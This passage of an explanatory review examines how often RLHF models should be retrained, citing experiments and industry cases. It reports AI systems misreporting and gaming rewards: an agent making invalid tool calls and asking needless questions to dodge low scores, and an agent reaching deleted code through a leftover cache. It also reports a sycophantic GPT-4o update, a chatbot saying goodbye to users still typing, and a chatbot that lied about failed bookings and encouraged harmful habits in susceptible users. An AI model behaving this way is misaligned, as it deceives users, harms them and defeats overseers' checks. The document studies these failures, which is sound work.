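| Chatbot (Bai and colleagues) | Almost none | Large improvement, but newer data did better |

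The chatbot is the hardest case to explain this way. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001, and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the policy's reward by less than 0.1 points on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.1 changes the predicted chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be completely unnecessary, yet their policies improved a great deal before starting to exploit the reward model.

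Other differences between games and text probably mattered too. A pretrained language model already writes sensible responses, so the first labels cover behaviour close to what the developer wants, whereas the Pong policy started with random moves. The language reward models also started from pretrained networks, while the reward models for games learned from images without pretraining. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were harder to exploit.

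The length of the task may be just as important. The summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' work had fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words), and each received a single score. In a game, the policy collects predicted reward at every step, so it can repeat a slightly overrated action thousands of times. Ibarz and colleagues noticed that their reward models were less accurate over short stretches of play, and that agents could exploit rewards given at slightly the wrong moment.

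None of these experiments varied one of these factors alone. There is good evidence that the penalty slows reward hacking, but not enough to conclude that it is why fixed labels often worked for text.

### Fresh responses without fresh human labels

By 2024, many developers had stopped using a separate reward model. Methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) train the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, which is simpler and takes less compute. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked whether a policy performs worse if it never trains on its own responses.

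Let g(y) = log(π(y) / π₀(y)), which measures how much more likely the policy has made response y since the start. For a winning response w and a losing response l, all the policies in the main comparison minimised

(g(w) − g(l) − c)²

where c is a fixed target. Training raises the winner relative to the loser until the gap reaches c. In offline training, the pairs came from a fixed dataset. In online training, the current policy wrote two new responses and a preference model picked the winner. That model had learned from the same human comparisons as the offline policy, so neither method used any new human labels.

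Tang and colleagues found that online training gave better responses than offline training at the same KL divergence, and reached a higher peak quality, on all four datasets they tested. The advantage was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. The result is more convincing because they tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method. However, another model judged the responses, rather than people.

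They then tested five possible explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| New responses cover a wider range of behaviour | Not enough to explain the gap |
| The fixed dataset contains too many poor responses | Not enough to explain the gap |
| Offline policies are worse at telling which response is better | They were better at this, but wrote worse responses |
| The gap comes from training on winners and losers as pairs | It remained with a different type of loss |
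| Larger policies would close the gap | It remained as the policies grew |

The change that reliably helped offline training was using responses similar to those of the starting policy, so that the policy learned from choices between responses it might actually write. Recognising the better of two unfamiliar responses is a different skill from writing good ones, and it did little to improve the policy's own responses.

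This result also counts against the penalty as a full explanation, because the online policies did better without staying closer to the starting policy. It separates the benefit of new responses from the benefit of new human labels, which earlier experiments had combined. Letting the policy write new responses takes computing time but no human labour, as long as an existing model can judge them. Only new human labels can correct that model's mistakes. Both online and offline policies eventually got worse during training, because the human data behind them was fixed.

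The language models in these experiments are small or old by current standards, and Tang and colleagues didn't test the best models of 2024 either. None of the experiments compared several retraining intervals, but a 2026 study has since done so. Many models now also work as agents, in sessions far longer than a 48-token summary. Longer sessions give the policy more chances to repeat a small trick, so in this respect the Pong rallies may be a better guide to agents than the summaries are.

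## How much is gained by retraining more often?

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) retrained the same Google DeepMind language model at intervals ranging from 64 to 200,000 labels. Their best method matched one-off training with less than a tenth of the labels. Only part of that reduction comes from retraining more often, because the method also selects better questions.

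### Four schedules for one model

The policy was a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, which had learned to imitate good responses but had not yet been trained on preferences. The prompts were all different and covered subjects such as writing, coding and maths. The researchers used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test. Each training prompt produced one comparison, so no run could use more than 200,000 labels.

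The simulated judge was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored two responses, turned the difference into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and chose between them at random according to that probability, so it sometimes picked the lower-scoring response.

To measure progress, Asghari and colleagues had the new policy and the starting model answer the 1,000 test prompts. The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the new policy's response, so 50% means no improvement.

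| Schedule | Responses the judge compares | Retraining interval | Updates over 200,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | The starting model's | All the labels | 1 |
| Periodic | The latest version's | 25,600 labels (400 batches of 64) | About 8 |
| Continuous | The latest version's, picked at random | 64 labels | About 3,100 |
| Continuous with chosen questions | The latest version's most informative pair | 64 labels | About 3,100 |

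Periodic retraining starts again from the original models each time, using every label collected so far, while the continuous schedules adjust the existing models. The simulated judge answers immediately, so feedback delay does not affect the results.

### Small updates without a collapse

Continuous retraining repeats these steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
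2. The judge compares two of the 16 for each prompt.
3. The reward model takes one training step on the 64 choices.
4. The policy takes a training step on the judged pairs, and on the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards for each prompt.
5. The policy takes another step on 64 further prompts, for which only the reward model scores the responses.

When the policy trains on response y from a pair, the main part of the update is

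(p − ½ + c) ∇ log π(y)

where p is the reward model's probability that y beats the other response, ∇ log π(y) is the change that makes y more likely, and c is a small positive constant. Each pair counts twice, once for each response. If p is 0.8 for the better response and c is 0, the two responses get signals of +0.3 and −0.3. With c = 0.05 (an invented value), they get +0.35 and −0.25.

Asghari and colleagues call c an "affirmative nudge". Without it, the policy improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Going back to an earlier version or training more slowly limited the damage, but both gave a lower win rate than the nudge did. The nudge weakens negative signals. This may help because making a response less likely doesn't specify what should replace it, so many negative signals can push the policy towards text that nobody would choose.

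A penalty also discourages sudden changes by tying the policy to a running average of its own recent versions, rather than to its starting model as in the earlier language-model experiments. The policy can therefore move a long way over thousands of updates, as long as it moves gradually.

### Asking about the most disputed pair

The fourth schedule replaces the random choice in step 2. Asghari and colleagues put an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model, adding less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each network has a fixed random part and a part that trains on the judge's choices. The random parts keep the networks' predictions from matching on comparisons that the data don't settle.

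Sixteen responses make 120 pairs. For each pair, each of the ensemble's 100 members predicts the probability that the first response will win. The software sends the judge the pair whose predictions have the greatest variance.

Suppose all 100 members give the first response in pair A a 50% chance. For pair B, half of them give 10% and the other half give 90%. The average is 50% for both pairs, but the variance is 0 for pair A and 0.16 for pair B. An answer about pair A adds little information because all the members make the same 50% prediction, while an answer about pair B shows which half is closer to the truth.

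In one of the researchers' examples, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

### Where the tenfold saving comes from

One-off training needed more than 200,000 labels to match the win rate that continuous retraining with chosen questions reached with fewer than 20,000. Periodic retraining and continuous retraining with random questions also beat one-off training, but The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, notes that neither did as well as continuous retraining with chosen questions. The tenfold saving in labels therefore overstates the gain from more frequent retraining alone.

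The move from one-off to periodic training is the best test of the retraining interval, because the training method stays the same. The move from periodic to continuous training shortens the interval by a factor of 400, but it also adds the nudge, gradual updates and a different choice of training pairs, so we can't credit all of the improvement to the interval. The last move mainly tests the effect of how questions are chosen. It also changes the reward model's output layer, but a similar change didn't help the other schedules.

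Choosing questions can save labels even if the policy never changes. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) retrained only the reward model as answers came in, and needed far fewer queries when an ensemble guided the questions. Asghari and colleagues put the savings in earlier work on choosing questions at a factor of two to five. If that range applied here and the two effects multiplied, frequent retraining would account for another factor of two to five. This is a rough guess, since the earlier experiments used a narrower range of prompts and some also retrained the policy.

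### The projected 1,000-fold gain

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method would need only a million labels to match one-off training on a billion. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each method's results:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here w(n) is the win rate after n labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The win rate is 50% when n equals a and then climbs towards 100%, faster if b is larger.

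The experiments stopped at 200,000 labels. A million labels is five times that number and a billion is 5,000 times, so small errors in b greatly change the predicted gain. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the full method as for one-off training. With the same tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, the gain at a million would be about 230 if b were 1.8 times as large, and about 5,200 if it were 2.6 times as large.

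The formula also assumes that both methods would approach a 100% win rate with enough labels. The real gain could be much smaller if the full method levelled off below that. If one-off training levelled off first, it might never catch up, however many labels it had.

The simulated judge is another reason for caution, including about the tenfold result. It both supplied the training labels and scored the finished policies, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge's quirks would score higher. Its choices also followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as the learner's reward model assumes. Real people disagree with one another, get tired, and may prefer A to B and B to C but C to A.

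Simulated labels are also free, and Asghari and colleagues developed all four methods by trial and error. With a fixed dataset, a developer can try 20 settings on the same labels. A continuous run collects labels on its own policy's responses, so each new attempt needs new labels. If one continuous run needs a tenth as many labels as the fixed dataset, five full trial runs with people could need half as many.

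### From labels to hours

Suppose a person takes one minute to read and compare two responses, and a full-time year is 1,600 hours.

| Labels | Hours | Full-time years |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 333 | 0.2 |
| 200,000 | 3,333 | 2 |
| 1 million | 16,667 | 10 |
| 1 billion | 16.7 million | 10,000 |

The measured saving is then about 3,000 hours. The projected saving is almost 17 million hours, or about 10,000 years of work. No developer would have spent that long labelling data for one model, so the projection is better read as a claim about quality that developers could not otherwise achieve.

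Questions chosen to be informative may also take longer to answer. In another example, the most informative pair consisted of two long explanations that reached the same conclusion by different reasoning. If such pairs took two minutes each instead of one, collecting a tenth as many labels would take a fifth as many hours.

Under the same assumption, short intervals would be hard to sustain with human labellers. One person would need just over an hour to provide 64 labels, and the policy couldn't change until they finished. With 64 people working at once, the batch could take a minute, but every update would have to wait for the slowest person. Ten people could supply the 25,600 labels for periodic retraining in about a working week, the interval Anthropic used in 2022. A product with enough live users might collect them in hours.

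A developer can avoid the wait by letting the policy keep generating responses while the previous ones are still being processed. The learner then trains on responses from an older version of itself, and *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* studies how much this hurts performance. Of the methods tested, an online form of direct preference optimisation was the most robust to older responses, and larger policies were more robust than smaller ones. Pushing for still more speed reduced performance.

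### What short intervals cost in computing and checks

Retraining from scratch in each round quickly increases the total computation, because each round trains on all the earlier data again. If each of B rounds adds the same amount of data, the total training is (B + 1)/2 times as much as training once at the end.

| Retraining interval | Rounds for 200,000 labels | Total training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
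| 200,000 labels | 1 | 1 times |
| 25,600 labels | About 8 | About 4.5 times |
| 64 labels | 3,125 | 1,563 times |

Gradual updates avoid the drawback in the last row, but they still use more computing per label than one-off training. In the continuous method, the policy generates 32 responses per label, 16 to the judged prompt and 16 to an extra one. The judge sees two of these 32 responses, a query rate of about 6%. One-off training needs four responses per label, two for the judge and two for practice.

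Even so, the method reaches the same win rate with 20,000 labels and about 640,000 responses, compared with 200,000 labels and 800,000 responses for one-off training. The response counts leave out the computation needed to score responses and update the models, so they don't show which run uses less computation overall.

Frequent updates also leave less time to check each version. If people compared each new version with the old one on 1,000 prompts, checking would take almost 16 times as many labels as training, so a developer would have to rely on automatic checks or inspect only some versions. Fresh labels do not replace such checks, as the reversed reward in Ziegler and colleagues' work showed.

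### What should carry over from one round to the next?

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied over-optimisation on a slower schedule of four rounds. Over-optimisation is the form of reward hacking in which the predicted reward keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a separate reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for the human judge. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, then trained the policy for 6,000 steps against a fixed reward model.

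In the first round, the judge's score for the policy's responses collapsed once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive score even at that divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between predicted and real quality remained after the fourth.

More rounds also meant more labels, so the experiment didn't test how often to retrain with a fixed number of labels. But one version trained each reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons. Its fourth reward model led to much less over-optimisation than its first, though both were trained on the same amount of data. This supports Anthropic's earlier finding about the value of labels on better responses.

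A developer also has to decide what to keep after each round. Wolf and colleagues compared several options:

| Carried over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All of them, a sample of fixed size, or only the newest | Keeping all of them worked best |
| Reward models | Only the newest, or a combination of all of them | Little difference with small reward models; combinations did better with larger ones |
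| Policy | Restart from the original, continue from the latest, or start partway between | Restarting was the most reliable |

Continuing from the latest policy worked worst. The policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the next two rounds. Starting partway between the old starting point and the latest policy gave steady improvement, but the runs with the worst over-optimisation still didn't recover. Restarting from the old starting point avoids carrying over the effects of over-optimisation, but discards what the policy learned.

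This seems to conflict with the success of continuous retraining, which never restarts the policy. The results may differ because of how long the policy trains before new labels correct the reward model. Wolf and colleagues allowed 6,000 steps, while Asghari and colleagues allowed two. A policy that exploits a mistake in the reward model for only two steps has little to unlearn. Neither team tested this explanation directly, and the nudge and the larger models may also matter.

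Keeping all the comparisons makes each round slower, but at this scale human labelling would take longer than computing. Four rounds took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. At a minute each, 4,000 human comparisons would take about 67 hours.

Fresh labels can also fail to correct a mistake. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy's responses determine what the reward model is trained on next. If the reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences everywhere, fitting it to the latest responses can leave it wrong about others. The policy then moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and the new data can reinforce the error. In their simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was small, and a larger one helped considerably.

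Their remedy changes the reward during the policy's training. In its simplest form, the policy maximises

r(y) − k(r(y) − U(y))G(y)

where r(y) is the predicted reward for response y and U(y) is its true value. G(y) measures how strongly training on y would change its predicted reward, and k sets the strength of the correction. A response that the reward model overrates therefore loses reward before anyone labels it. Since U is unknown in practice, Gauthier and colleagues estimate the error from how the reward model's predictions changed in its latest update. If the prediction for a response has just fallen, the correction assumes that it was too high.

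The experiment used a Llama model with one billion parameters, and another model judged answers to 817 questions. With access to the simulated judge's true preferences, the corrected policy won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The practical version, without that access, had a small advantage, winning 55% (242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties). The policies being compared retrained equally often, so the experiment doesn't show that a longer retraining interval would have been safer.

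### How many rounds does theory require?

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, analysed preference learning in B rounds of m comparisons each. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of a response, such as its accuracy and length, and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The shortfall is the difference between the best possible policy's score and the learner's, where the score includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. To get the shortfall down to about ε, their method needs

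m ≈ d/(γ²ε²) comparisons per round and B ≈ d log d rounds

The constant γ gets smaller as the possible differences in reward grow, because it is hard to infer the size of a difference from a nearly certain choice.

The number of rounds doesn't depend on ε. With d = 10, the theorem's exact condition, B ≥ d log B, holds from 36 rounds onwards. Leaving out γ and other constants, a shortfall of 0.1 takes 1,000 comparisons per round, or 36,000 in total. A shortfall of 0.05 takes 4,000 per round, or 144,000 in total, over the same 36 rounds. Under these assumptions, a developer who wants a better policy should collect larger batches rather than retrain more often.

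The learner can be very unsure about a comparison only a limited number of times. With d features, the reward model can be wrong in only d independent ways, and each informative batch reduces the uncertainty in at least one of them. Within about d log d rounds, there must be a round in which the policy has little left to learn. The theorem doesn't identify that round, so the method tests every version of the policy on a validation set and keeps the best, as DAgger does.

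Nobody knows what value of d to use for a neural network, so the formula can't set a schedule for a real model. Diminishing returns are clearer in simpler problems such as the duelling bandit, where the learner repeatedly compares two options from a fixed list to find the one that beats all the others. Its regret is what it loses by comparing worse options. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) gives a method whose regret after N comparisons in B batches is proportional to N^(1/B), apart from logarithms and the number of options. It also proves a lower limit on regret with the same factor, divided by B².

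| Batches (B) | N^(1/B) for a million comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 12 | About 3 |

Going from one batch to three makes this factor 10,000 times smaller, while going from six to 12 makes it only about three times smaller. Wolf and colleagues' results also levelled off after three rounds, though their problem was much harder. Regret also includes every poor option shown during learning, which matters more with live users than with paid labellers who only help produce the final model.

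Theory also distinguishes how often a learner retrains from how long it waits for feedback. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (2020) covers problems where the reward is again a weighted sum of d features and the situations can arrive in the worst possible order. If the learner sees feedback only at the end of each batch, it can need about √N batches to achieve the best possible regret over N decisions, or 1,000 batches for a million decisions. If it sees each result immediately, it can wait until it has learned enough to justify changing its policy, so it needs only about d log N changes, or about 140 for the same million decisions when d is 10. For a language model, this suggests retraining when the reward model starts to make mistakes on new responses, instead of after a fixed number of labels.

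### Comparing responses the policy rarely writes

More rounds don't help much if people judge the same kind of response in every round. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the usual approach as passive exploration, because the only new responses are the ones the policy happens to generate. A model that almost never produces a correct proof may be trained for many rounds before it produces one that people can reward.

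In Xiong and colleagues' theory, two policies generate the responses. The main policy makes the best use of the data so far. The second stays fairly close to the main policy but generates responses that the reward model can't yet reliably compare with the main policy's. If the starting dataset is varied enough, the second policy can be the original model. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, had a large starting dataset of this kind, with 1.5 million existing comparisons, to which Meta added about 1.4 million new ones.

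Without such a dataset, developers use simpler ways to vary the responses. Meta compared responses from several versions of its model, as Anthropic had, and also adjusted how randomly the model chose its words. Asghari and colleagues go further by choosing the pair of responses that their ensemble disagrees about most. But all 16 candidates come from the current policy, so the ensemble can't select a correct proof if none of them contains one.

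Another approach builds exploration into the reward model itself. In the version in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model minimises

prediction error − α × (the best score any policy could get under this reward model)

where α sets how much the second term counts. If two reward models fit the comparisons equally well, training favours the one that promises a higher best score. The policy then tries the responses behind that promise, and people compare them in the next round. Many of these responses will turn out to be worse than predicted, so the method depends on fresh labels. A developer who trained a policy for a long time against such a reward model without updating it would be inviting the over-optimisation that Wolf and colleagues observed.

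## What happens when the feedback comes from live users?

Retraining after every 64 labels is hard to sustain with paid labellers, but users of a popular product react to its model all day, at almost no cost to the developer. They react in the course of their own work, so the developer has to use software to guess what each reaction meant.

### From accepted suggestions to a new model

Cursor, a code editor company, uses feedback from live users to train its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion, or ignores it. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

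Bad suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the policy does best by showing only suggestions with a p above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

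To raise the average reward J, Cursor uses the policy gradient:

∇J = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s)]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the change that makes the action more likely. E is the average over the actions the current policy takes. Software estimates this average from recorded suggestions, which works only if the current policy made them.

The weighting that Arumugam and colleagues applied to old feedback can correct for how often the new policy would repeat each suggestion, but the estimate gets noisier as the old and new policies become more different. Reweighting also can't show how users would react to suggestions that the old policy never made.

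Cursor gives each new version of its model to users and trains the next one on their reactions, retraining every 1.5 to 2 hours. It gets feedback on every suggestion shown, a query rate of 100%, but none on the moments when the model shows nothing. The feedback usually arrives within seconds.

Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both changes are relative, programmers accept about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, programmers who used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions would now see 79 and still accept about 30, while the unwanted ones would fall from 70 to 49. So the benefit is mostly fewer interruptions. These are the company's own figures, and it gives no details of how it compared the two models.

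An attempt to reproduce the loop had too few users to test it properly. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open version in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer makes other edits or doesn't accept it within ten seconds. For the reported results, a language model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a model about 20 times its size. This shows that the training method can raise scores given by a language model, which is much easier to arrange than winning programmers' approval.

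### Updating a coding agent every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes on larger jobs in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. But a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out. By 2026, Cursor was also training Composer on its real users' behaviour, in a cycle that takes about five hours:

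1. The current version works with users, and software in the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through automatic tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it replaces the old version.

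The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data. Short cycles keep that data on-policy or close to it. Cursor expects that training on older data would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor hasn't published the full reward, but part of it depends on the edits the agent makes. Feedback from users usually arrives within an hour of an edit. The edit was probably useful if the user leaves it in place, and probably not if they send an annoyed message.

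Cursor measured both reactions in an A/B test, which gives the new version to some users and the old version to others. With the improved Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. These are also the company's own results, and it didn't report sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are close to what the training probably rewards, so they are weak evidence that the code got better.

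### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues describe two exploits that Composer learned from this training. Both were cases of reward hacking.

The first involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those examples never received a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task.

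Training could encourage broken calls that were missing from its data, probably because the other attempts at hard tasks often scored badly. Training made those attempts less likely, and because probabilities have to add up to one, the broken calls became more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

The second exploit was to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, but the agent couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, and the reward never discouraged asking too many questions. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised.

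The Tab model also gets a reward of 0 when it makes no suggestion, which works well because the programmer keeps typing. But someone who asked an agent for a change and got a question is still waiting for the change.

### Do live users expose exploits sooner?

Cursor argues that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but easier to detect. Users complain when their code doesn't work, which alerts developers to each exploit, whereas a policy that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score.

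The two examples only partly support this. In both cases, the policy had learned to get around the feedback from users, and the company's staff had to change the rules. Simulations can reveal cheating too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the agent recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Monitoring software helped the company catch this without any users.

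Frequent updates also give the policy more chances to learn an exploit. A five-hour interval allows about 34 updates a week. If an exploit takes ten updates to become common, the developer has about two days to notice it, compared with ten weeks if updates are weekly. But a correction can reach users within hours, so the shorter interval is an advantage if the developer is already measuring the behaviour that goes wrong. This is easier to do for a falling edit rate than for flattery.

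### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse. It called this an early assessment and didn't report a test of the ratings on their own.

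The update passed its automatic tests, none of which measured sycophancy. It also did well in an A/B test. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this mistake. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well on all three. Four OpenAI employees said users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

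OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so frequent retraining can't explain the episode. Close monitoring after the release helped. By Sunday, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over concerns about behaviour even when A/B results were good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

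Waiting longer to collect feedback may not be enough, though. If people come back every day to a model that flatters them, return visits will also reward flattery. Some users did stay attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. About 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at 100,000 people.

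### Hearts, goodbyes and character chatbots

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) ran a clearer test of how a single user signal affects a model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a reward model to predict which of a chatbot's responses would get a heart from the user. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of responses, so the query rate was very low. The researchers then trained the policy on a combination of three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They changed only the weight on hearts and tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

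| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Responses containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The policy with the highest weight sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was still typing. For every 100,000 responses, it got about 28 extra hearts and wrote about 2,000 extra responses containing "bye". Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

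The reward model had seemed reliable because, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave. But none of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the check couldn't show what would happen when one was. Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing the lower weight. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response is already helpful.

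Another Meta team decided against training directly on such signals. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for chatting in character on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators supplied the main reward. The team had found four problems with user signals:

- Users tend to skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward model favours long answers over questions.
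- They often give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when flattery is common.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, get a different ratio of positive to negative ratings from others, so the reward model can score the topic instead of the response.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the predicted rating of the latest response.

The team used predicted user reactions only to help choose good responses for the training data. The annotators' reward model could still be over-optimised, a problem that had already appeared in controlled experiments. Version 12 beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model for user conversations, but in only 43.7% according to one for internal test conversations. In a live test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team then aimed to keep predicted win rates below 65%, and live measures improved again over the next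 three versions.

The same project provides some of the best evidence from live users that fresh data helps. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same starting point, one on users' recent conversations with the latest model and one on conversations with older versions. Use per active user was 10.6% higher for the policy trained on recent conversations.

Their reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to late September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of September's batch but only 57.2% of October's. Retraining with the October batch raised agreement on it to 72.1%. All these gains are in engagement, which was Meta's goal, but more time spent chatting doesn't necessarily mean people are better off.

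### What if only a few users reward bad behaviour?

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had simulated a more serious version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models acting as users. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about habits such as drug use. In another, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error.

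The chatbot behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging harmful habits and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, because the simulated users rewarded this.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from the conversation and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Responding to each group differently let it improve its ratings from one without lowering its ratings from the other. Targeting so few users also makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 13% chance of seeing none of them.

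The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training data, reduced harmful behaviour only a little, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

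Williams and colleagues used simulated users and deliberately had some of them reward harm, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such users are. It does show that a small number of them can be enough for a model to learn harmful behaviour, and that a good average rating may hide the harm to them.

### A disputed experiment on persuasion

Users can also reward a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary preference training makes this more likely. On a reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. On a programming task, it wrote code, and its reward depended on passing the two simplest tests.

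The researchers then asked 35 people to check the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to check the programs, with ten minutes for each. Training made people approve more outputs but hardly improved correctness. The last two columns show how often people accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
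| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained policy made up more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could still pass every test the students wrote.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who also worked on the manipulation study, later found serious problems with the reading experiment. Their ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* explains that the training software cut each story so short that about 87% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could judge only how convincing an argument sounded, and the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly.

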